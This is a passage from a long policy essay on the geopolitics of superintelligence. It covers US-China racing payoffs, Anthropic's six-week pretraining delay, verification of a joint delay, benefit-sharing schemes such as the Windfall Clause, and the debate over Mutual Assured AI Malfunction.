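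A supporter of racing has a strong reply, because much depends on those numbers. On the paper's assumptions, being at a rival's mercy is as bad as extinction, so enmity is 1. If racing carries a 10% total risk of catastrophe, including war, and a joint delay is still worth 0.95, a state should hold back only when it is at least 90% sure that its rival will. If the risk is 50%, it needs to be only 36% sure. The assumption of a decisive advantage makes racing more dangerous, but it also makes misplaced trust more harmful. The second effect outweighs the first unless the danger is large, and Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

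In one of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

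Other points support the reply. Roussel and colleagues found that closely matched states may race despite the danger. A government that already holds concentrated power may not worry about the threat to democracy. China might not attack American data centres, because doing so would risk nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman answer that China might hope to keep a cyberattack or a conventional strike limited. They cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly went to war, although the players did not risk real retaliation.

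The Manhattan Trap still seriously weakens the case for racing. Someone who believes the winner would gain a decisive advantage can't also treat the race as an ordinary contest that the United States can enter at little risk. Katzke and Futerman also point out that the United States can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to build superintelligence. But their argument gives a government sufficient reason to stop only if that government thinks the combined danger is high or already has good grounds to trust its rival.

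### States that cannot win

About four fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. They would bear the risks of an AI race that their governments have no realistic chance of winning.

Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, consider what would happen without international coordination. In their model, who prevails depends overwhelmingly on access to AI. Once AI does most AI research, the best systems also improve the fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. They think middle powers, such as Britain or Brazil, are especially vulnerable to automation, because a government has little left to bargain with if foreign companies run large parts of its country's economy.

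On these assumptions, a middle power with a w of 0, much like a cosmopolitan, wants the leaders to slow down together. If it values a superpower's safe victory at 0.8 and a joint delay at 0.95, it prefers the delay even when the race carries no risk of catastrophe. But it isn't racing, so it can't offer to slow down in exchange.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* suggests four strategies for middle powers: specialise in part of the AI supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or use AI from several countries. The choice of strategy affects safety. A country that makes something the leaders can't do without can ask for safety measures in return. One that aligns closely with the United States may stop being neutral about the AI race and come to want an American victory.

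Many governments may not see their position this way. In *The Awareness Gap*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers underestimate how fast AI is advancing and are damaging their own interests as a result. One of his worries is that they will obstruct AI progress, which someone who wants a delay might welcome. But if he is right that they underestimate the pace of AI, they won't push hard for a delay, even though it would serve their interests.

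Amadori and colleagues may also exaggerate how hopeless the position is. Their conclusion depends on the leader keeping its best AI to itself. If other countries can steal it, copy it or download something nearly as good, more of them will stay in the race, and more will have to agree to a joint delay.

### How little a lone delay buys

AI companies face a smaller version of the same problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He also worried that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers. According to Downes's commentary on the essay (2026), Anthropic had said that a pause by one laboratory would only change which laboratory was ahead.

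On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The delay was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling this a very substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

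In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who describes the model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research and its competitors' research continued during the delay. At 2 to 3 days per delay, it would take about 150 such delays to gain a year.

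Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days, and Amodei suggested that the law require 60 to 90. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Effect according to Lifland | Effect according to Gould and Bostock |
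|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later | – |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| Longer waiting period | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later, for 60 days |

Waiting periods do more because they slow every later generation of models, although researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates rely on the same underlying model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They also measure only when dangerous AI arrives. Six weeks of security work could make Anthropic's own model considerably safer even if it hardly changed that date, which gives a company a selfish reason to delay alone.

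A country is better placed than a company to slow down, because it can slow all its companies at once. The United States could use part of its lead over China to work on safety without falling behind. Amodei seems to think that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees, because he expects safety to take many years and the American lead is much shorter. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If a year is enough, the United States can do most of what is needed alone, out of national interest, but a decade-long slowdown would require China's agreement.

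Lifland would still have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it was serious, and resume as slowly as it safely could if China was determined to race. That makes sense in an assurance game, where each side is waiting for a sign of the other's intentions, but in a prisoner's dilemma China would use the time to catch up.

### Can each side check on the other?

A joint delay depends on verification, and the first payoff table supports Katzke and Futerman's view that imperfect checks can work. In that table, the risk was only 2% and each state was tempted to cheat. Assuming that the other side starts racing too if inspectors catch a cheat in time, and that the cheat then loses its advantage, a 12% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating a bad bet.

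If the delay only postpones an even race, it is worth 0.75 to each side instead of 0.95, and the necessary chance of detection rises to 94%. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the necessary chance of detection would be 25%. So states that agree on what happens after the delay, or on how dangerous the race is, can rely on much weaker inspections.

At present, the easiest thing to check is whether a country is building very large data centres. Satellite images can show the construction, and other countries can track electricity use and chip purchases. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could provide more evidence. None of these methods is perfect, but a state cheating on a large scale would have to evade all of them.

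It is much harder to know what a data centre is doing, because the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Barnett and Scher's research agenda lists as an open question how governments could make sure that computers they already know about aren't being used to violate a halt. Closer inspection might make this possible, but it could also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security.

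Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence largely avoids the conflict, because a project to build it would look different from civilian AI and the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. That was a reasonable guess if governments were going to build superintelligence in dedicated facilities, but it fits less well now that private companies lead development and use their data centres both to serve customers and to develop their next models. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

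Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to monitor, but limiting them alone would leave another gap. In the modelling of Anthropic's delay, postponing one run gained only days because research continued. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted for a coalition led by the United States and China would therefore restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. But some research needs only a few people and a modest number of chips, which satellites cannot detect. A treaty could limit the total computing power each company uses for AI research, as the AI Futures Project recommends, but inspectors would again have to distinguish research from ordinary use.

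Detecting cheating in time may be the hardest requirement. The 12% figure depends on the other side learning of the cheating early enough to respond. Discovering a violation is no use once the cheating state has built a decisive system, and inspectors will have less time to find violations as AI research speeds up.

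## Who should receive the gains from advanced AI?

Even a delay that both sides can check will probably end, and someone will then own very powerful AI. If it works as intended, it could earn enormous sums, and nationalists and cosmopolitans disagree about who should get them. The answer also affects how much danger each group will accept, because people are less willing to take a risk when they won't share in the gains.

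### Two answers

On the nationalist view, the gains from a country's AI belong first to its own people. Americans invest in American AI companies, their taxes have funded some of the research behind them, and many of the data centres are in their towns. American workers may also be among the first to lose their jobs to AI, which gives them a strong claim on the gains. If Congress taxes an AI company and wastes the money, American voters can remove the members responsible, but they have no such control over a foreign ministry or an international fund. A nationalist can be glad when foreigners prosper and still think it isn't the American government's job to pay for it.

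Cosmopolitans hold that a person's claim to the gains doesn't depend on where they were born. They conclude that much of the gain should go to poor countries, because a dollar usually does more for someone poor. They can also dispute that the investment was national. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that generative AI unlocks value in training data that people produced over centuries, and many of those people were not American. The chips depend on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A nationalist can answer that the chip suppliers have already been paid, but this answer is weaker for the people whose writing was used as training data, most of whom received nothing.

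A narrower argument is that people should be compensated for the risks they bear. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) object in *The Windfall Clause* to a future in which very few companies collect the profits after "humanity at large" has borne the risk. People can agree with this without believing that everyone has an equal claim to the gains. A factory that endangers its neighbours owes them something, even if it doesn't owe them a share of its profits. Many nationalists would accept that principle between countries, at least when another country is endangering theirs. A government with a foreign weight (w) of 0 would compensate the countries it endangers only if they could make it worthwhile.

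### How sharing changes the acceptable risk

Suppose a country with 4% of the world's people, about the American share, can gamble on advanced AI. If the gamble succeeds, its citizens' welfare doubles and nobody else's changes. If it fails, everyone on Earth dies. Let each person's welfare be 1 at present and 0 if they die, and let p be the chance of failure.

Counting citizens alone, the gamble is worth 2(1 − p), which is better than the present as long as p is below 50%. Counting everyone equally, success raises the world's average welfare only from 1 to 1.04. The gamble is then worth 1.04(1 − p), and it breaks even at a risk of about 4%. For values of w in between, the break-even risk is

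0.04 ÷ (0.08 + 0.96w)

A government with a w of 0.1 would therefore accept a risk of up to 23%, less than half the risk it would accept at a w of 0.

Now suppose that each foreigner gains a fraction g of what each citizen gains. The cosmopolitan's break-even risk becomes 1 − 1/(1.04 + 0.96g).

| Each foreigner's gain, compared with a citizen's | Risk at which a cosmopolitan breaks even |
|---|---|
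| Nothing | 4% |
| A tenth | 12% |
| A quarter | 22% |
| Half | 34% |
| The same | 50% |

The table assumes that sharing leaves citizens no worse off. That is roughly true of a new scientific idea, which foreigners can use without taking it away from Americans, but not of money. If citizens lost one unit of welfare for every unit that foreigners gained, sharing would leave the world's total welfare unchanged and the cosmopolitan's limit would stay at 4%.

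However, money usually does more for poorer people. The average foreigner has very roughly an eighth of the average American's income, and economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. Each unit of welfare that Americans gave up might then produce about eight abroad. If Americans gave away three quarters of their gain, they and foreigners would each end up 25% better off, and nationalists and cosmopolitans would both accept the gamble up to a risk of 20%. So sharing money makes cosmopolitans more willing to gamble and nationalists less willing. Eight is too high for such a large transfer, since extra dollars matter less as the recipients get richer, but sharing should still shift each group's willingness in the same direction.

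With the same numbers, each foreigner's welfare would have to rise by 11% if the gamble succeeded to make up for a 10% risk of death. If foreigners gained one unit of welfare for each unit the citizens gave up, this compensation would take more than two and a half times the citizens' entire gain. It would take a third of that gain if foreigners gained eight units for each unit given up.

Foreigners might also lose if the gamble succeeds. Dennis, Manning and colleagues warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that worker-replacing AI could erode the advantage many poorer countries have in labour-intensive industries. If success left foreigners 5% worse off, the world's average welfare would fall slightly, so a cosmopolitan would refuse the gamble even with no risk of failure.

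The example compares the gamble only with leaving things as they are. Nationalists and cosmopolitans might both accept more risk if a rival would otherwise build the AI, as with the race-risk threshold, and less if waiting would make it safer to pursue the same gains.

### From a principle to a contract

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom thought that companies and countries should commit to this early, while nobody knows who will win and each gives up little by promising. A company could promise to share only its profits above some extraordinary level, such as a trillion dollars a year. The principle leaves open who would decide what benefits humanity and what would happen to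 a winner who broke the promise.

O'Keefe and colleagues turned the idea into a contract, the Windfall Clause, in which an AI company would promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The donation rate would rise with profits, as in an income tax, but the brackets would depend on the size of the world economy.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band that the company would donate |
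|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe $488 billion, a little under 10% of that profit. If the company had a 1% chance of earning that much, the expected cost of its promise today would be about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They argue that American company law should allow such a promise, since courts judge a donation by what it was expected to cost when the company made it. They compare the promise to stock options, which can be worth little when a company grants them and billions later.

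The clause would help foreigners much less than its headline sum suggests. Split among 10 billion people, $488 billion is about $49 each, which would add 0.2% to average income. That might matter a lot to the very poor, but it would hardly compensate anyone for a 10% risk of death. At today's world output of roughly $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profit would owe only $800 million.

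A nationalist would rather tax the windfall and let elected governments spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, and would let the Windfall Clause reduce what companies owe if the clause and taxes together became too heavy a burden. They see two advantages in a contract. It needs the consent of one company rather than a political majority, and it can send money abroad. A nationalist would see both as drawbacks. Companies might also use accounting tricks to avoid paying, or break the promise, and O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause alone probably can't prevent this.

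### Sharing more than money

Dennis and colleagues describe three things that countries could share. The first is the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and training for researchers. The second is access to finished systems, for instance through cheaper subscriptions or models that anyone can download. The third is some of the income, as cash, company shares or contributions to a fund.

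Sharing resources does the most to help a country develop its own AI, which matters if it fears depending on foreigners, but it can also help the country build something dangerous. Access to AI spreads more easily, and much of it already happens through ordinary business. By January 2025, people in most countries could use the leading American chatbots, though not in China, Russia or Iran. Dennis and colleagues therefore consider whether special efforts to share would be redundant. Markets are less likely to reach people without computers or reliable internet access, so they suggest starting with digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, which carry little risk.

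Companies and governments have so far done little beyond this easier kind of sharing. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle. In 2019, OpenAI came closer to a windfall clause than most companies by capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigning anything beyond the cap to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, although the nonprofit kept a stake of about a quarter. The United States announced a Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI in 2024 and pledged $100 million, or about 30 cents per American. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that many international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

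### What foreign aid implies

Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much governments value foreigners' gains. In *Why World Redistribution Fails*, Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002) modelled 118 countries that each tax their own citizens to reduce inequality at home. These taxes barely change worldwide inequality, because most of it is between countries. A single world income tax that counted everyone equally would cut the global Gini coefficient from 0.69 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is maximum inequality.

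Actual aid is tiny by comparison. Kopczuk and colleagues calculated that, to give as little as it did, the United States would have to value a foreigner at 16% of an American on average, and at as little as 1/2,000 of an American in the poorest countries.

An alternative explanation is waste, since a government that counted everyone equally would still give little if it expected to lose the money to corruption. The model yields only the product of w and the share of aid that the government expects to do some good, so it can't separate indifference from pessimism about aid. The 16% could mean a w of 0.16 with no waste, or a w of 1 with 84% waste. Waste is a less convincing explanation for the poorest countries. Even a w of 0.1 would imply that the government expected to lose 99.5% of the money, and charities that give cash directly to poor families lose far less than that.

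The exact figures are less reliable than the general conclusion. The economists have to assume how much more a dollar helps a poor person than a richer one, and that governments consider welfare at all when deciding how much aid to give. Some aid also buys military bases or diplomatic support, in which case the true weight governments give to foreigners' welfare is even lower.

Aid is also a poor guide to how much risk a government may impose. In the gamble example, a w of 0.16 would allow a 17% risk of killing everyone. Most people think killing a foreigner is much worse than failing to help one, so a government that gives little aid might still refuse that risk.

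### American exports and Chinese assistance

The Trump administration's American SI Exports Program openly serves American companies by helping them sell AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" (SI), abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department picked 33 groups of companies whose exports will get priority in government reviews (Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Microsoft and IBM are among the 19 companies that lead these groups, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026).

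During President Trump's visit to Asia that month, the White House announced plans for American companies to supply government clouds in the Philippines and Malaysia, and equipment for a data centre in Brunei worth nearly $1 billion. Stan (2026) noted in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* that several of the technology deals were intentions, negotiations or offers rather than signed contracts. The White House titled its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Economic Deals for American Workers* (2026), presenting the deals as a benefit to Americans.

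China uses much more cosmopolitan language. In July, 29 countries including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its founding agreement says that AI should serve all humanity, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). In November, Xi offered $20 million for cooperation on AI among Asia-Pacific economies, but the money also covers clean energy and small businesses (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)).

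These sums are small. Even if each training place cost $50,000, the 5,000 places would cost $50 million a year, about 0.03% of the value of China's core AI industries, which Xinhua puts at $175 billion. A government with a w of 0 could easily spend that much to win foreign support and influence global rules.

Neither programme is therefore good evidence of a w above 0, but both could still help foreigners. A Malaysian ministry that buys American cloud services presumably expects them to be worth the price. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, which may help poor countries more than the training places do, whatever the companies' motives. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier can also use such help to coerce the countries that receive it. A country that runs its public services on one foreign company's cloud will find it hard to refuse demands from that company's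 government.

### When sharing serves the sharer

A government that cares only about its own citizens can still gain by sharing the benefits of AI. It can offer access to AI only to countries that follow safety rules, or help other countries defend their networks against attacks that might spread. Dennis and colleagues cite a precedent in space, where the United States gives satellite-tracking data even to China because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites.

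Sharing could also make a rival less desperate to win. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader can take more precautions when the follower's enmity is lower, so a credible promise to share the gains with China could make Americans safer too. But China knows that a winner with overwhelming power would have little reason to keep its promise.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states researching AI, one ahead of the other, and look for a bargain that both would want to keep. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs. In the model, each discovery brings ordinary benefits and may also be the breakthrough to "transformative" AI, which rewards the first state to reach it and harms the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both.

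Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If either state breaks the bargain, the race resumes. If the bargain holds, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

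Whether the states accept depends on the size of the lead and the value of ordinary AI:

- If ordinary AI is worth little, a large enough lead prevents a race. A hopeless laggard takes the deal, or gives up without one.
- If ordinary AI is worth more, a deal may work only when the lead is neither too small nor too large. This is most likely when discoveries come quickly, each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough, and a great deal depends on who gets there first.
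- If ordinary AI is worth too much, both states race whatever the lead.

In one of Stafford and Trager's worked cases, the leader and the laggard will agree to share only if the lead is exactly two discoveries. If the lead is one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking, and if it is three or more, the leader prefers to race because it will probably win anyway. When Stafford and Trager make losing less bad, the leader refuses to share at any gap, so higher stakes can make a deal easier. Nobody knows how to convert these discoveries into months, so the model doesn't show whether the present American lead is the right size for a deal.

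Paying the laggard to stop racing can fail where sharing technology with it works. The leader would pull further ahead each year until the laggard was no longer a threat, and would then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money and race while it still could. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. In some versions of the model, the deal holds even when one side can't observe what the other is doing.

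### Does sharing arm a rival?

A nationalist can object that the bargain works only by keeping a rival strong enough to be dangerous. Civilian AI is also hard to separate from military AI, since a system that repairs a hospital's software may also be able to attack a power grid. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes a similar danger even in joint safety research, which can advance a rival's capabilities or reveal sensitive information. Washington restricts chip exports to China because of the same worry.

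The history of nuclear weapons gives the objection some support. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager cite studies which found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons and eventually to get them.

But one of those studies also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Other research found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some countries to join, especially after India's nuclear test in 1974, when most major suppliers began to insist on non-proliferation agreements. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, because American and Soviet protection also reduced many allies'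 need for a bomb.

A leader can also limit what it shares by holding back its newest technology, as in the model, or by offering a service it can switch off instead of an AI model the rival can copy. But a rival will value such a service less because the leader can switch it off. China is unlikely to abandon its own AI research in return for something Washington could withdraw during the next crisis.

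The bargain also has a serious gap for anyone who fears loss of control, because it rests on the assumptions that accidents are damaging but never fatal and that the breakthrough is safe for whoever makes it. The deal slows the laggard but guarantees that the leader will reach the breakthrough. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that, for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban on some research might be better for humanity.

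Under the nuclear treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their own weapons and made the offer to all other countries, so neither superpower had to accept second place. The treaty is therefore better evidence for a bargain in which the United States and China jointly offer AI to countries that agree not to build the most dangerous systems than for one in which China gives up the race.

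## What may a country do to a rival's people for the sake of its own?

Many people who put their own country first still think that harming foreigners is worse than failing to help them. By that standard, a government does worse if it wrecks foreigners' computers, or gambles with their lives to win an AI race, than if it keeps the gains from AI for its own citizens.

### Helping and harming

International law already reflects this view. The philosopher Robert Goodin (1988) pointed out in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that a government must in some respects treat foreigners better than its own citizens. Under customary international law, it may dam a river and leave its own citizens downstream short of water, but not if the river flows into another country. It may let factories emit fumes that damage its citizens' health, but not if the fumes cross the border.

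On the conventional view, as Goodin reconstructs it, a nation is like a club whose members make sacrifices for one another and share the benefits. Outsiders have no claim on the benefits, so members may not impose the costs on them. Goodin rejects this view, partly because many countries deny full benefits to foreign workers who have contributed for years, and concludes that nationality has no moral importance of its own. A nationalist can reject that conclusion and still accept the rules about rivers and fumes.

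David Miller is a political philosopher who defends special duties to compatriots (Geoffrey Miller, who spoke at the National Conservatism conference, is a psychologist). In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (2005), David Miller argues that national attachments are valuable in themselves and justify some favouritism, but that a government must also respect foreigners' human rights, which includes not harming them. In *National responsibility and global justice* (2008), an article that shares its title with a 2007 book, he argues that justice requires protecting everyone's basic rights. According to *Does Global Egalitarianism Provide an Impractical and Unattractive Ideal of Justice?* (2008), the book rejects global equality, which Miller thinks would burden productive countries and undermine self-determination. CEME's *And Who is My Neighbour?*, another defence of national obligations,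 also describes universal duties as mainly duties not to cause harm.

Cosmopolitans start from equal concern for all people. The philosopher Peter Singer (2004) would accept special duties to fellow citizens only if they can be justified impartially.

Here, a moderate nationalist is someone who accepts strong duties not to harm foreigners. Other nationalists recognise no duties to foreigners, and avoid harming them only when harming them would also hurt their own country.

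A moderate nationalist in effect uses a low foreign weight (w) for helping foreigners and a high one for harming them. A single w can't represent this position, because it counts a foreigner's death the same whether a government caused it or only failed to prevent it. In the earlier gamble, success benefits only citizens and failure kills everyone. A government that used a w of 0.16 for both helping and harming would accept a 17% risk of failure. One that counted foreigners' gains at 0.16 but their deaths in full would accept only 4%, the same as a cosmopolitan.

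If foreigners gained as much as citizens, the cosmopolitan would accept a 50% risk but the moderate nationalist only 16%, because the nationalist would still give foreigners' gains little weight against their deaths. This looks odd, since the foreigners might want to take the gamble themselves, and the obvious remedy is to ask them.

### Five acts

The table gives a judgment on what each view permits, from the mildest act to the most severe.

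| Act | Whom it harms | No duties to foreigners | Moderate nationalist | Cosmopolitan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips | Rival companies and their customers | Yes, if it helps the country | Usually | If the world gains |
| Sabotaging an AI project | Its owners and users | Yes, if the reprisals are bearable | In self-defence | To prevent a greater harm |
| Threatening data centres | People nearby, and far more if war follows | Yes, if the threat works | As a last resort | As a last resort |
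| Imposing a risk of extinction | Everyone | Yes, if the odds favour citizens | Only a tiny risk without consent | Only if the alternatives are worse |
| Permanent dominance | The whole rival population | Yes | No | Almost never |

Refusing to sell chips to China is the only act on the list that is mainly a failure to help. China has no more right to American chips than to American grain. This is less clear when the US government also stops companies in other countries from selling to China, because it is then blocking trade between two willing foreign parties.

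The purpose of the controls matters too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to track advanced chips as carefully as enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states. Keeping chips from terrorists protects Chinese citizens as well as American ones, while keeping Chinese companies a few months behind mainly protects an American lead.

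A cosmopolitan would weigh the costs and benefits to everyone. Suppose chip controls cost China 1% of its income, or about $200 billion a year. If governments valued a life at a fifth of the American figure, or $2.8 million, the controls would be worthwhile if they cut everyone's risk of death that year by about 1 in 120,000. So a cosmopolitan would mainly want to know whether the controls make a race safer or more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity. Controls that doubled the American lead would therefore leave the American safety level unchanged if they also doubled China's enmity.

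### Restraint without goodwill

Sabotage is a harm, and neither a moderate nationalist nor a cosmopolitan would allow it merely to keep a country ahead. But both accept self-defence, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which every great power could claim to be sabotaging its rivals in self-defence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

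MAIM is supposed to deter both the United States and China from starting projects that could quickly lead to superintelligence, such as one in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If the United States started such a project, China, fearing American dominance or a loss of control, would spy on it and disrupt it before it was finished, much as Katzke and Futerman warned. Knowing this, the United States has little reason to start. The same reasoning applies to China, and neither government has to trust the other or care about its people.

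The response would begin with espionage and could escalate through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from everyday services. They hope the standoff will end in a slow, jointly supervised project to build superintelligence, with an agreement to share the benefits. They say they are not advocating attacks, just as analysts of MAD were not advocating nuclear war.

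A strike on a remote data centre might kill few people, so its morality depends mostly on what it could lead to. If it had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed 500 million people, the expected death toll would be 5 million. A cosmopolitan who counted only people now living would need the strike to cut the risk of human extinction by at least 0.06 percentage points. A moderate nationalist would probably require a larger reduction, since most of the dead would be people the government had put in danger.

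Both also have to accept that if the United States may sabotage a Chinese project in self-defence, China may do the same to an American one. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called such threats unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that other states could regard it as an act of war. That reply is reasonable if a project really aims at dominance, but weaker if a rival has mistaken a commercial project for one that does.

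### Could a rival tell when to act?

Such mistakes are likely because it is hard to see what a rival is building. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that AI development has no red line as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at the point where AI does all AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that AI takes over this work in small steps, so a government can always say that it hasn't crossed the line, and that little time might remain once it has. MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspectors, but without inspectors a government may not know when to carry out the threat.

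Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections leave months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with such an attack. Early, limited sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far.

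The power grid example is of limited help. Both governments would notice a national blackout, so the only doubt is about the response. With automated research, they might disagree about whether anything had happened.

Even well-timed sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI reports that in war games about AI, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued, but more slowly. Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it.

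Some arithmetic shows how serious this last point is. Suppose that a standoff is worth 0.95 to a state, that a successful race is worth 0.98, and that a race which a rival stops leaves the state worse off than the standoff by k. Racing is a bad bet if the chance of the rival stopping it is above

0.03 ÷ (0.03 + k)

If k is 0.05, a 38% chance of sabotage is enough to deter the state. If k is 0, the state would lose nothing by trying, so only a 100% chance would deter it. The threat therefore has to include some loss beyond the failure of the project. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the expense of hardening a project against attack, which a state would bear even if no attack came. MIRI thinks a strong enough threat would probably have to extend to other targets, which would make it more dangerous.

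### Would the threat lead to war?

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither rival could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near paranoia. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on threats of missile strikes.

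Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. This seems partly right, because China would have reason to fear an American superintelligence even if nobody had written about MAIM. But governments can still make the danger worse, and some of the advice they are getting is contradictory. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and harden them, while both countries promise not to attack each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry harder to disrupt. Mazarr argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first.

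The choice between attack and resilience depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country gains mastery over another. If so, attacks would gain little and resilience is the safer policy. But if AI can improve itself very fast, a country whose project is hardened against attack might gain mastery before anyone could stop it.

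In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then 60% likely that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These estimates are guesses, but they suggest that a government shouldn't count on threatened sabotage to stop a race, or assume that nobody will try it.

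### What Americans would accept in a war

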